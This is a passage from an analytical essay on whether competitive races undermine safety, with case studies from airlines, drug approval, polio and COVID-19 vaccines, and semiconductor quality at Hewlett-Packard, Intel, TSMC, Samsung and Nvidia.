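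Flying on American jets became safer overall after 1978, even with the riskier entrants, most likely because the forces already lowering risk, such as better aircraft and shared findings, were stronger than any effect of entry. People who switched from driving to cheaper flights were also safer. The result most relevant to premise 2 is that new firms were probably more dangerous than experienced ones, even though they flew the same types of aircraft and could read the same accident reports. An airline can learn from shared findings what caused a crash, but it still has to build its own maintenance and training.

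### Competition over AI in the cockpit

*The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Hunt, 2020) examined whether aviation companies were cutting corners to adopt AI. It found limited evidence of a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their standards to keep up with one another, and some evidence of a slow race to the top. Gupta's (2020) summary of the report describes companies applying AI first to tasks such as predicting maintenance needs and planning routes, where a mistake does not bring down an aircraft. They can develop standards on these tasks before moving on to flight control.

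Either strict regulation or companies' own caution could explain the slow adoption of machine learning in aviation. A manufacturer gains little by rushing software that it cannot certify, and companies did move faster where approval was easier. But those are also the uses where failure does the least harm, so a careful company with no regulator might have chosen the same order. Engineers also had no accepted way to show that a machine-learned component was safe enough for flight control, which would have slowed any company that wanted such proof for its own reasons.

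The earlier contests show that regulation is not enough. De Havilland did more than the rules required, but the rules did not yet cover cabin fatigue. The regulator chose not to issue a public order in McDonnell Douglas's case. The agency that certified Boeing's MAX is the same one whose strictness is supposed to explain the industry's caution over AI. Fear of losses did not prevent the MAX crashes either, although by January 2020 Boeing put their cost at about $19 billion.

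Regulation probably explains much of the caution, but it works best when several regulators check one another. A manufacturer needs many countries to accept its aircraft, so a lenient regulator at home gives it only a limited advantage. Gupta stresses how much the industry depends on countries recognising one another's approvals. After the Ethiopian crash, China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the MAX before the FAA did. European regulators then did their own review of Boeing's changes before letting it fly again.

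## Medicines and proof before sale

A drug company, like the maker of an airliner, cannot sell its product until a regulator accepts the evidence for it. Since it cannot release early, it has to finish its proof before its rivals do to get ahead of them. Premise 3, the claim that fear of a rival cuts testing short, should therefore be weaker for medicines than for self-driving cars.

The proof comes from three phases of trials on people. Phase 1 mainly checks whether a drug is safe. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in enough patients to give a firm answer. A good phase 2 result is the closest thing a medicine has to a demonstration. The trials typically take five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never reach the market, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen,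 Gurun and Li, 2020). By some estimates half of the drugs that reach phase 3 fail there, which means many medicines are successfully demonstrated but never go on sale.

### Closer finishes, longer trials

DiMasi and Faden (2011), in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D*, examined five decades of patents and development records and concluded that drug companies were racing one another, rather than waiting for a new kind of drug to succeed and then copying it, as critics of the industry complain. Part of their funding came from the American drug industry's trade association, which has an interest in that conclusion, but the dates support it. Tufts CSDD (2009), the drug development research centre where DiMasi worked, reported that the median time the first drug in a class had the market to itself fell from 10.2 years in the 1970s to 2.5 years in the early 2000s. Since the early 1990s, nearly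 a third of the later drugs had entered human trials before the drug that beat them to market.

The gap has stayed short, according to the centre's later figures in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Drug Companies in Competitive Development Races to be First to Market* (2015). The median was 2.7 years for classes that opened between 1998 and 2011, and 2.3 years for those that opened from 2005. In the later period, 90% of the followers had started human trials, or had asked the FDA for permission to start them, before the FDA approved the first drug.

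The gap between the winner and the runner-up roughly measures how much sooner patients got the first drug of its kind because the winner entered. This assumes the runner-up would have worked at the same pace without the winner. In a typical class today, the gap is two or three years. The time saved shrinks as rivals finish closer together, much as the first-success formula predicts.

A shorter gap between rivals does not mean that any of them finished trials faster. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a Tufts count of 377 drugs approved between 2008 and 2018, in which average trial time rose from 83.1 months in the first six years to 89.8 months in the last five. It suggests that competition itself is one reason, because a new drug has to show an advantage over those already on sale, which often takes a larger or longer trial. Rivals can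 therefore raise the standard of proof when the regulator compares products with one another.

*Timelines of translational science* suggests that the length of a drug's trials depends more on the maturity of the underlying science than on whether the drug follows a rival. Among 102 drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014, followers spent an average of 8.9 years in trials, compared with 9.8 for the first drugs of their kind. Drugs whose trials began after the science had matured took 8.5 years, compared with 11.5 for those whose trials began too early.

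Crowding also reduces variety. *Anticancer Drugs Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that the share of cancer drug approvals with a new mechanism of action fell from 38% in 2009 to 12% in 2020. According to the drug manufacturer Mabion, the consultancy L.E.K. calculated that a quarter of the roughly 13,600 pairings of a drug with a biological target in development involve just 38 targets. Dasgupta and Maskin predicted this bunching, though it isn't all waste, since a second drug may help patients who did not respond to the first.

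### Learning when to stop

Drug companies usually find out quickly when a competitor's trial has failed, because the news moves share prices. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed drugs in phase 2 trials between 1997 and 2014 and measured how often companies dropped a project after a rival had dropped one. A rival's failure could encourage a company by leaving it more of the market, or discourage it by suggesting that its own drug may have the same flaw.

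Companies became 23% more likely to abandon a drug after a competitor's drug using the same technology failed, and more than twice as likely if the failed drug also treated the same disease. The failure of a competitor's drug that treated the same disease with a different technology made no difference on average, although companies facing little competition became less likely to quit. Krieger repeated the analysis on projects less likely to have failed independently and concluded that the result did not come from similar drugs failing at about the same time for the same reason. He estimates that if companies had not learned from competitors' failures, they would have run phase 2 trials for 1,683 more quarters in total, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

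Some of what each firm learns from exposure therefore reaches its rivals, which weakens premise 2. However, news that an approach does not work spreads most easily. That news saves money and spares volunteers a useless drug, but it may do little to help a company fix an effective drug that has a dangerous side effect.

Competition may also reduce what companies reveal. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish trial results voluntarily, apparently to keep knowledge from rivals. Where the law requires disclosure, competition made companies report sooner but also change the stated objectives of their trials more, according to a study by Rathee, Malik and Salandra described in Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025). A company that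 changes its objective after the trial has begun can make a disappointing result look like a success, so faster reports are not necessarily more informative.

### Haste at the company and at the regulator

The clearest evidence of haste inside drug companies comes from what they do after their own drugs fail. Large companies often buy the rights to drugs invented by small biotechnology firms. A buyer may screen 80 to 100 firms to find one or two opportunities, then spend most of a year checking the science and negotiating the contract. In *Negative Shocks May Hit Twice in Pharmaceutical Development*, Hermosilla (2020) examines what happened to this process after a company's own drug failed in phase 3. He used about 400 such failures at 20 of the largest companies between 2000 and 2015, and treated their timing as close to random.

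In *Rushed Innovation*, Hermosilla found that licensing roughly doubled in the year after a failure, and that the drugs companies licensed in that year were about 10% less likely to reach the market than others. He suspects that the problem arises in the last stage of the deal, when hurried negotiators settle for poorer contracts. The size of the effect depends on the method. In an earlier draft, *Reactive Outsourcing of Technological Innovations* (2018), he estimated that a failure raised the chance of licensing by almost 50% and the chance of later abandoning the licensed drug by about 15%, and only at some companies.

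Hermosilla did not test whether a rival's progress makes companies rush in the same way, though it might. His results show that under the approval rule, a company that rushed into a badly chosen drug lost its money when the drug failed its trials. Hill and Stein's hurried biologists, by contrast, could publish their poor structures and leave others to redo them.

The regulator can also hurry. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published a correction. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the original figures showed that 14% of the drugs approved near a deadline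 and 3% of the others had later received a "black box", the FDA's most serious label warning, or left the market. The corrected shares were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226. The correction reduced the ratio between the shares from nearly five to three, and the new shares represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs.

Two papers dispute the wider worry that review deadlines make approved drugs less safe. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that reviewers could not have discerned most later safety problems from the information they had. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had written to the journal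 about Carpenter's study, co-wrote both papers. The second finding is compatible with Carpenter's, because deadlines could change when the FDA approves its riskiest drugs without changing how many it approves. Drugs approved near a deadline would then have more safety problems, but the overall rate would stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues studied informal deadlines, which avoided the argument over formal ones. In the United States, 15% of drug approvals come in December, compared with the 8% expected from an even spread, and other countries show the same surge. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. They were no more novel than others, and companies did not time their applications to fall due then, so the most likely explanation is that officials were finishing pending reviews before the holidays. Cohen and colleagues estimate that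 the surge leads to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, assuming the drugs caused the extra reported effects. They also point out that faster review may help patients overall if regulators are normally too cautious.

No rival caused this haste. An approval rule gives the agency some of the company's power to rush a medicine to market, and the agency's staff have their own deadlines.

### One approved vaccine, five factories

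Competition continues after approval, when several companies may make the same medicine. Ball, Shah and Wowak (2018) studied 939 recalls by 64 drug companies between 2002 and 2014. According to a summary from Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business, they concluded that competition may lead companies to lower their manufacturing standards, resulting in more recalls. They also suspected that makers of generic drugs, the cheap copies sold after a patent expires, report fewer of the recalls left to their own judgement. This is an association across companies and products, so other features of crowded markets, such as older factories, may explain part of it. The mechanism is plausible, though, because pharmacies treat approved copies as interchangeable and buy on price, so manufacturers have little profit to protect and cannot charge more for a cleaner factory. Premise 4, that buyers cannot see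 reliability in time to reward it, fits generic drugs better than airliners.

The polio vaccine shows that a successful trial does not guarantee safe manufacturing. In 1954 American doctors gave Jonas Salk's vaccine, which contained virus killed with formaldehyde, to more than 400,000 children. On 12 April 1955 the trial's director announced that the vaccine prevented most paralytic polio, and the government licensed five manufacturers the same day. Within two weeks doctors were reporting paralysed children. Most of them had received vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories in California, one of the five manufacturers.

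Two of Cutter's production pools, enough for 120,000 doses, contained live virus. Vaccine from these pools gave about 40,000 children a mild form of polio and permanently paralysed 51. Some children infected their families and neighbours. In all, the outbreak paralysed 164 people and killed 10.

The trial was large enough to detect a fault as common as the one in Cutter's vaccine. If the trial's vaccine had been as dangerous as Cutter's bad pools, it would have paralysed about 170 of the children who received it. The trial missed the fault because Cutter made none of the doses. Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis supplied them, and three laboratories tested each batch for live virus. Companies also had to make a run of consecutive safe batches before they could supply the trial. After licensing, the government dropped that requirement and released vaccine based on the manufacturers' own tests.

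The virus had survived in clumps of cell debris that the formaldehyde did not penetrate, and the safety tests used samples too small to find it reliably. Cutter had found live virus in some earlier batches and thrown them away. It did not have to report batches to the government if it did not intend to sell them, so neither officials nor the other manufacturers could see how often the process was failing.

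Rivalry did not obviously cause the Cutter disaster. Five companies received licences on the same day, so none could beat the others to approval, and the pressure for speed came from parents and politicians who wanted children protected before the summer polio season. But having more manufacturers increased the amount of proof needed. The trial had tested vaccine from two companies, and the government treated the result as evidence about five factories. In May, federal officials halted vaccination, inspected the plants and ordered all five manufacturers, not only Cutter, to use better filtering and more sensitive tests.

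### Six bets on a COVID-19 vaccine

In January 2020 scientists in China published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus, and laboratories around the world began work on vaccines at about the same time. By the spring of 2023 more than 180 candidates had entered human trials, and about 50 had won approval from at least one government. That is more than a quarter, compared with the usual tenth for drugs, although some governments required much less evidence than others.

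In June 2020 the FDA published its standard for COVID-19 vaccines. A vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of cases, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. In October it added that companies must follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. The American government backed six leading candidates through Operation Warp Speed.

| Vaccine | Efficacy in its main trial | American authorisation |
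|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 95% | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | 94% | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 66% | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | 90% | 13 July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | 76% | never |
| Sanofi and GSK | 58% | never |

The trials counted slightly different outcomes and faced different variants of the virus, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. Other well-funded attempts failed. The American company Merck dropped two candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses. The University of Queensland abandoned one that caused false positives on HIV tests. CureVac, a German company using the same messenger RNA technology as Pfizer and Moderna, withdrew its application in Europe after its vaccine proved only 48% effective.

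Backing several Covid-19 vaccines at once was most useful as insurance. Nobody had licensed a messenger RNA vaccine before, and in the spring of 2020 a cautious official might well have preferred a conventional design. If the government had picked one of the six candidates at random, it would have had a one-in-three chance of a vaccine by the end of December and an even chance by the end of February. Competition between the two leading candidates saved very little time, because they finished a week apart. If both had failed, the first American vaccine would have come eleven weeks later, from Johnson & Johnson.

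Public money paid for factories to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Taxpayers would have lost the stock if it had failed, but a successful vaccine could go out within days. Moderna, which had never sold a product, received nearly $1 billion for development as well as advance orders. Pfizer took no American development money, but it had an order worth $1.95 billion, payable only if the vaccine won authorisation, and its partner BioNTech had a German grant. Both began their phase 3 trials on 27 July. Development money was therefore not essential for a company as rich as Pfizer, but without it Moderna would probably have been slower and fewer of the six developers would have started large trials at once, so the gain from many attempts depended on government funding.

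The severity of the epidemic also sped up the proof. Pfizer's trial could not measure its vaccine's effect until enough volunteers had caught Covid-19. During a bad autumn, 170 of the roughly 43,000 volunteers did, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. With fewer infections, the same trial might have taken much longer, however many companies were competing.

In September 2020, nine Covid-19 vaccine makers publicly promised not to ask for authorisation until a phase 3 trial had shown that their product worked, even though the prize for being first was enormous. They were worried that politicians would push the FDA into an early decision and that the public would then refuse the vaccine. The Russian government had registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August, after tests on 76 people and before phase 3 had begun. The later trial reported 92% efficacy, but the government had approved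 the vaccine without that evidence. The contrast suggests that the approval standard, more than the companies' patience, kept the testing long elsewhere, though the American companies also had reputations to protect.

The factories were again a weak point. Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer, was making vaccine ingredients for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca in one Baltimore plant. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson found that a batch of its ingredient, enough for up to 15 million doses, was contaminated with AstraZeneca's. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant, so none of the batch reached patients. Inspectors then found dirty conditions and poorly trained staff, and in June the agency told Johnson & Johnson to discard about 60 million more doses. Congressional investigators later estimated that nearly 400 million doses were lost in total.

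The government had licensed Cutter's factory on trust, and Cutter sold its bad vaccine under that licence. Sixty-six years later the FDA withheld permission from a different factory, and the fault there wasted money and time but injured nobody. The number of vaccines being attempted was part of the cause, because the government had booked space for two rival vaccines in a plant with too little experience of either.

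### What approval leaves for later

Approval guarantees that a medicine worked in a trial, for the people and doses the trial included. It gives much less assurance about harms too rare for the trial to find. Johnson & Johnson's trial gave its Covid-19 vaccine to about 22,000 people. One developed an unusual blood clot, but a single case could not show that the vaccine was responsible. In April 2021, American officials paused the vaccine after six similar reports from 6.8 million doses. Later counts put the risk at about four cases per million doses. By the rule of three, a trial that gave the vaccine to 22,000 people and found no cases could have ruled out only a risk above roughly 140 per million.

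Of 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 later had a safety problem serious enough for a boxed warning, a public safety notice or withdrawal, according to a study summarised by Patient Care Online. Such problems were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline, which supports Carpenter's result with a later set of drugs. Only three of the 123 new safety events were withdrawals, so in most cases doctors learned to use the drug more carefully.

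Accelerated approval also postpones part of the proof of efficacy. The FDA lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, and requires further trials to show that patients benefit. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* estimates that the programme brought drugs for conditions other than cancer to patients about 4.5 years sooner, and that one in five of the later trials fell short of the agency's requirements. For cancer, *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* counted 166 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, companies had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still pending. The withdrawn uses had been on the market for a median of 3.8 years.

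*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 new cancer drugs granted accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020 later prompted FDA safety action. This was usually a new warning on the label, typically about two years after approval. Six drugs received a boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons. The study had no comparison group of cancer drugs with ordinary approval, so it cannot show that the faster route made the drugs more dangerous.

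A race between drug companies could most easily do harm under accelerated approval, because the first company to show early signs that its drug works can sell it years before proving a benefit. When a drug class is crowded, a company has more reason to take that route, but doctors also have other drugs to use if the later trial's results are disappointing, which reduces the harm from a mistaken approval.

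## Chips and failure rates the buyer can measure

A computer maker that buys memory chips by the hundred thousand can test them on arrival and log every later failure, whereas doctors cannot count how often one factory's pills fail and passengers cannot work out most robotaxi companies' crash rates. Premise 4, the claim that buyers cannot see reliability in time to reward the firm that has it, should therefore be weakest for chips.

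### What a buyer can count

A factory makes hundreds of chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and the yield is the share that work. Each chip the company sells has to cover the cost of making nearly seven chips at a 15% yield, but only one and a third at 75%.

Customers care more about two other measures, quality and reliability, which the OTA's *Manufacturing* distinguishes. Quality is how well a chip meets its specification at one moment, usually on delivery, and engineers report it as the percentage of chips that fail a test. Reliability is how well chips keep working in service, reported as failures per hour of use. Quality depends mostly on control of the production line and reliability more on the design, so a cleaner factory may deliver fewer defective chips without making the good ones last longer.

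Random manufacturing flaws leave some chips working but weak, and these tend to fail soon after they enter service. Makers and buyers catch many of them with burn-in, running new chips hot so that the weak ones fail before installation. The failure rate of the remaining chips then stays very low for hundreds of thousands of hours.

Buyers had good reason to measure failure rates. A trade newspaper estimated in 1980 that finding and replacing a faulty chip cost $5 on a circuit board, $50 in a finished system and $500 once a customer had the system. *Component news 255*, a newsletter for engineers at the instrument maker Tektronix, included a worksheet for deciding, from a chip's expected failure rate, whether testing every one would save money. IBM and the telephone equipment maker Western Electric made many of their own chips, partly because they needed reliable ones. A toy company might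 not test its chips at all and instead wait for customers to complain.

Ordinary consumers were much less able to judge reliability, as the OTA found with colour televisions. Consumer Reports surveyed nearly 200,000 owners and rated every Japanese brand better than average, while it rated the leading American brands, Zenith and RCA, worse than average. But a survey of 60 repair shops ranked Zenith first and RCA third out of seven, and a family choosing a television had no way to check which survey was right.

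### Hewlett-Packard's comparison

In March 1980 Richard Anderson, a manager at the computer and instrument maker Hewlett-Packard, showed an industry seminar in Washington how the memory chips his company bought had performed. Hewlett-Packard had tested more than 300,000 of them, according to HP Memory Project, a collection of former employees' memoirs. Anderson's figures covered 16K chips, which store about 16,000 bits each, from three Japanese suppliers, apparently Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and three American ones, apparently Intel, Mostek and Texas Instruments.

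None of the Japanese chips failed on arrival, while 0.11% to 0.19% of the American ones did. In service, the Japanese chips failed at 0.010% to 0.019% per thousand hours and the American chips at 0.059% to 0.267%. A computer with two megabytes of memory needed about a thousand of these chips. If it ran all year, its owner could expect roughly one memory failure with the best supplier's chips and 23 with the worst's.

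The Los Angeles Times' *In the Chips* later reported that Japanese defect rates were 1/27 of American ones. That figure compares the in-service failure rates of the best Japanese supplier and the worst American one. The average rates differ by a factor of ten.

A large buyer could see a difference of this size quickly. If Hewlett-Packard had run 50,000 chips from each supplier for a thousand hours, or about six weeks, it would have expected 5 to 10 failures from each Japanese supplier and 30 to 130 from each American one. A robotaxi fleet would need years to drive enough miles for a comparison like this.

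American chipmakers were furious, and some accused their Japanese rivals of picking out their best chips for important customers such as Hewlett-Packard to win the market and then let standards slip. The OTA found this implausible as a general strategy because the rejected chips would have had to go to other customers, many of them in Japan. The American industry mostly accepted the test results as valid and argued about the reasons for them.

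American suppliers improved within months. The share of their chips that failed after burn-in at Hewlett-Packard fell from 0.97% in the first half of 1980 to 0.35% in the second half. The Japanese average barely changed, from 0.25% to 0.24%. One American supplier's rate fell from 1.20% to 0.20%, better than two of the four Japanese suppliers. The OTA credits part of the American improvement to competitive pressure from the publicity.

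This is the most direct evidence so far that competition can improve a product's dependability when the buyer measures it. The same customer was buying from Japanese makers over the same months, so a change in its test methods cannot easily explain the American gain. Still, shipments from a single maker varied a lot, and some American companies had begun to work on quality before Anderson spoke. Failures after burn-in are mostly early failures, and a maker could have cut them in six months by testing harder before shipping, without making its chips last any longer. In 1983 the OTA still would not say that American chips had become as reliable in service as Japanese ones, because that takes years to find out.

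The OTA's contractor also gathered figures from other buyers, and they are less one-sided.

| Chip and measure | Japanese makers | American makers |
|---|---|---|
| 16K, rejected on arrival | 0.87% | 1.7% |
| 16K, failures per thousand hours in service | 0.027% | 0.125% |
| 4K, rejected on arrival | 1.07% (one maker) | 0.53% |
| 4K, failures per thousand hours in service | none (one maker) | 0.052% to 0.102% |
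| 1K, failures per thousand hours in service | 0.076% (one maker) | 0.067% (one maker) |

With 4K chips, an older generation, buyers rejected twice as many from the one Japanese maker as from the Americans. That maker's chips had no recorded failures in service, but the figures omit the hours of use, so the rule of three can't be used to put an upper limit on their failure rate. Even among 16K chips, the ranges for American and Japanese makers overlapped. The best American maker's chips lasted better than those of two of the three Japanese makers, and the reject rate for one American company's shipments ranged from zero to 12.4%. A buyer who kept testing would have avoided the bad choices that would sometimes have come from relying on the maker's nationality.

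The Japanese makers' advantage came partly from how they used information about failures. Their own service organisations analysed breakdowns and passed the results to designers and factories. One American customer was surprised when a supplier sent a team of engineers to investigate a batch in which 0.25% of the chips were defective. More than 200 Japanese electronics companies financed a centre that tested components and shared its findings with them. Under Premise 2, rivals would keep such findings to themselves, but these companies paid to share some of them.

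### Intel and the habit of being first

A company may have little need for dependable production while it keeps getting to market first. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer 2019), a history based on company papers and interviews, describes how Intel, which invented several of the main kinds of chip, followed this strategy in the 1970s. Intel was first to sell complex chips that nobody else could make, charged high prices for them, and dropped them once rivals had copied them and prices fell.

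Intel's yields were routinely between 10% and 20%, its equipment ran about a fifth of the time, and Silicon Valley factories sometimes went weeks without producing a saleable chip. Intel's sales still rose from $4.2 million in 1970 to $854.6 million in 1980. The high price of a new chip covered the cost of the failed ones, so Intel gained more from being first with the next chip than from improving its production line.

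Intel's customers noticed its manufacturing weakness before its managers accepted it. In 1978 co-founder Robert Noyce came back from visiting Japanese customers worried that they expected far fewer defects than American makers delivered. In 1980 IBM told his co-founder Gordon Moore that Intel's yields were well below IBM's. The manager of Intel's Tokyo office kept reporting that Japanese factories had higher yields, but the head of component production later admitted that "nobody believed him, including me". From late 1983, Intel engineers visited the Japanese companies Oki and Sanyo to arrange for them to make some of its older chips, and found yields of around 90%.

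Intel had already begun to improve by then. Between 1980 and 1984 it tightened its testing, adopted Japanese quality methods and doubled its yields to about 50%. Some customers stopped inspecting its chips on delivery. Lécuyer reports that defects fell from 8.5 per million in 1980 to 1 per million in 1984, but the unit is almost certainly wrong. In late 1980, 0.04% of the chips from Hewlett-Packard's best supplier still failed after burn-in, which is 400 per million, and Japanese buyers considered about 100 per million good enough to stop checking a supplier's chips. Defects per thousand would fit much better, because Intel's 1980 figure would then be 0.85%, in the middle of the range for Hewlett-Packard's American suppliers early that year.

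Equipment still ran only a fifth of the time in 1984, and a new factory in Albuquerque could not make enough EPROMs, chips that keep their contents when the power goes off. NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi filled the orders.

### Rivalry, then relief from it

Starting in late 1984, Japanese companies cut EPROM prices by 90% in nine months. The price of Intel's most advanced EPROM fell from $30 to about $3, less than it cost to make. Craig Barrett, who took over Intel's factories in 1985, recalled in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that Japanese competitors often undersold Intel on its own products. Intel lost $200 million in 1986. By then, according to the Los Angeles Times, seven of the nine American makers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, had left the DRAM business.

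Buyers' tests do not fully explain why American makers left the market. By 1983 the OTA had reports that several American makers' 16K chips were on average about as good as Japanese ones. The American companies had caught up on what buyers were measuring, but most of them still left within three years. Once two suppliers pass the same test, a buyer chooses on price, and Japanese makers had lower costs because of their higher yields. They were also prepared to lose billions of dollars in the slump of 1985, often selling below cost.

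Intel's competition then eased, for several reasons:

- It stopped developing DRAMs in November 1984 and left the market a year later.
- In July 1986 the American and Japanese governments agreed a minimum price for Japanese chips, after Intel and other companies had complained of dumping, or selling abroad below cost.
- The yen rose, which made Japanese chips dearer in the United States.
- A lawsuit over copied code discouraged American computer makers from buying NEC's rival processors.
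- Intel refused to let any other company make its 386 processor, launched in October 1985. Until then customers had insisted on a second source for important chips.

Barrett meanwhile rebuilt production. He closed the weakest plants, and the company cut nearly 5,000 workers. He took factory managers to Japan to learn how to run the rest. Intel engineers had been tracing defects one at a time and proving that each reduced yield before removing its cause. They now followed the Japanese practice of cleaning everything, including the chemicals and gas lines. Intel asked equipment suppliers to maintain their machines inside its plants and paid them a bonus when the machines kept running.

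The most original change was a method called "copy exactly". Engineers perfected a process on a pilot line until its yield was high, then reproduced the whole line elsewhere, down to the lengths of the pipes. New factories matched the pilot line's yield almost at once, which had previously taken two years. No plant could alter its process alone. A company-wide committee had to approve each change, which every plant then adopted at the same time. Some engineers resigned over this, but it let every factory benefit from the others' experience. Competing firms that share nothing lose that benefit, as expected from premise 2.

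By 1992 Intel's yields were above 80% and its equipment ran 60% of the time. Lécuyer judges that Intel was by then on a par with NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu.

The effect of the rivalry is hard to separate from the effect of protection from it, but the dates help. Intel doubled its yields while it had little protection, so the threat from Japan and customers' complaints achieved a good deal without it. The methods also came from Japan. But the first round of reform left the factories too expensive to survive a price war, and the second was costly. Intel officials told the Los Angeles Times that without a halt to the dumping of EPROMs, the company would not have had the revenue to develop its later processors. This fits the economists' argument that competition supports quality only while firms still earn enough to have something worth protecting. But Intel had lobbied for protection, so it would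 be expected to make this claim.

Being the sole supplier gave Intel a further reason to improve. Computer makers that could no longer turn to a second company needed to know that Intel's factories were reliable. Intel's "Copy Exactly" method helped persuade them, since several identical plants could substitute for one another. Intel's monopoly therefore depended on customers believing in its reliability, at least while the 386 was new and the makers of rival computers were still choosing a processor.

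Other companies caught up without a monopoly. *Matching Japan in quality* (Finan, 1993) describes how the leading American chipmakers as a group caught up with the best in Japan. They all benefited, though, from the trade agreement and from Sematech, a consortium that the industry and the Pentagon each funded with about $100 million a year. Sematech tested new production machines thoroughly and told their designers what went wrong, so rival chipmakers shared findings about failures in equipment they all used. In July 1992 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that Sematech was on course to help American production equipment match Japan's but not surpass it. Some of the American recovery also reflected Japan's decline. *America's Industrial Resurgence*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Japan's economic troubles in the 1990s weakened many of the strongest rivals.

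### A few large rivals in Japan

The companies that set the standard came from a protected market rather than an open one with many small entrants. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) write that in the 1950s and 1960s the Japanese government used tariffs and quotas and all but banned foreign companies from investing in the country. The state telephone company bought only from four main suppliers, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Oki. These were large electronics groups with other products to support them, which helps explain why they could outlast American specialists in a price war.

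Japanese firms still competed hard with one another. The government tried to reduce the number of computer makers but largely failed, and six companies were still making mainframes in 1970. Langlois and Steinmueller follow the management scholar Michael Porter and credit strong domestic rivalry with making Japanese firms more competitive. European governments also used tariffs but later tended to back a single national champion. American companies came to supply 50% to 70% of the European market, while Japanese firms kept about 90% of their home market.

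The comparison suggests that protection works better when several protected firms have to compete for the same demanding customers. The evidence is weak, because Europe and Japan differed in many other ways, and Langlois and Steinmueller doubt that government policy was directly responsible for Japan's early performance. The leading firms also gave the Japanese entrants a lot of help. Texas Instruments and Fairchild, which had both invented the integrated circuit, licensed it to anyone, including Japanese companies, for 2% to 4% of the profits.

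### Three makers at the leading edge

At the start of this century, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips. Only three still can: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel. They name each generation of manufacturing process after a length, such as 3 or 2 nanometres, which no longer matches the size of any part of the chip.

Samsung announced 3-nanometre production first, in June 2022, using a new type of transistor. TSMC kept to a proven type for one more generation and began volume production at the end of December. By September 2023 Apple was selling iPhones with TSMC's 3-nanometre chips, and that generation accounted for 6% of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2023 and 18% in 2024. Samsung did not put its own 3-nanometre processor into a phone until July 2025, three years after the announcement. Earlier that year its phone business, which knew its sister division's chips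 better than any outsider could, had launched its main line of phones, the Galaxy S25, entirely with processors that TSMC made for the American designer Qualcomm.

Neither company publishes its yields, and press estimates come from unnamed people in the industry. Customers can count the working chips on each wafer they receive, so their orders are better evidence of yields than the press estimates are. But orders also depend on price, capacity and how well each process suits the customer's design.

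The three makers' launch dates were closer together at 2 nanometres, but their manufacturing was much less evenly matched. TSMC began volume production in the last quarter of 2025, as planned. Samsung announced a 2-nanometre phone processor that December, and Intel launched laptop processors made with its comparable 18A process in January 2026. Intel's finance chief had told investors in October 2025 that yields were high enough to supply the product but too low for normal profits, and might not reach an acceptable industry level until 2027.

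TSMC has by far the largest share of the market for making other companies' chips, so it gains experience from many more customers' designs than Samsung or Intel does. In April 2025 it reported that its 2-nanometre process had fewer defects than its previous three generations did at the same stage. This fits premise 2 and suggests that a dominant firm need not slow down, but it does not show what TSMC would do without those two rivals.

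### Nvidia's tests

The nearest modern equivalent of Hewlett-Packard's tests is Nvidia's testing of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of DRAM chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Nvidia is the main buyer, and it tests a supplier's stacks with its own processors before ordering them in volume. Only three companies make the stacks, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron, one of the two American companies that stayed in DRAM in the 1980s.

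In February 2024 Samsung announced the first 12-layer HBM3E stack. In May, the press reported that Samsung's HBM was failing Nvidia's tests because it ran too hot and used too much power, which Samsung disputed. SK Hynix began mass production of its own 12-layer stack that September. Nvidia reportedly approved Samsung's in September 2025, 19 months after the announcement. By then Samsung had publicly apologised for its disappointing results, and SK Hynix had overtaken it in total DRAM sales for the first time.

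Premise 4 fails completely here. Nvidia saw the weakness before buying, and the company that announced first lost the sales. This was possible because Nvidia has the engineers to run the tests, its orders are large enough to justify the cost, and one bad stack can ruin a processor worth thousands of dollars. Nvidia also wants a third supplier to keep prices down, so it had a reason to keep testing Samsung's stacks after they failed, much as the US Air Force had a reason to keep two makers of fighter engines.

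### Faults that pass every delivery test

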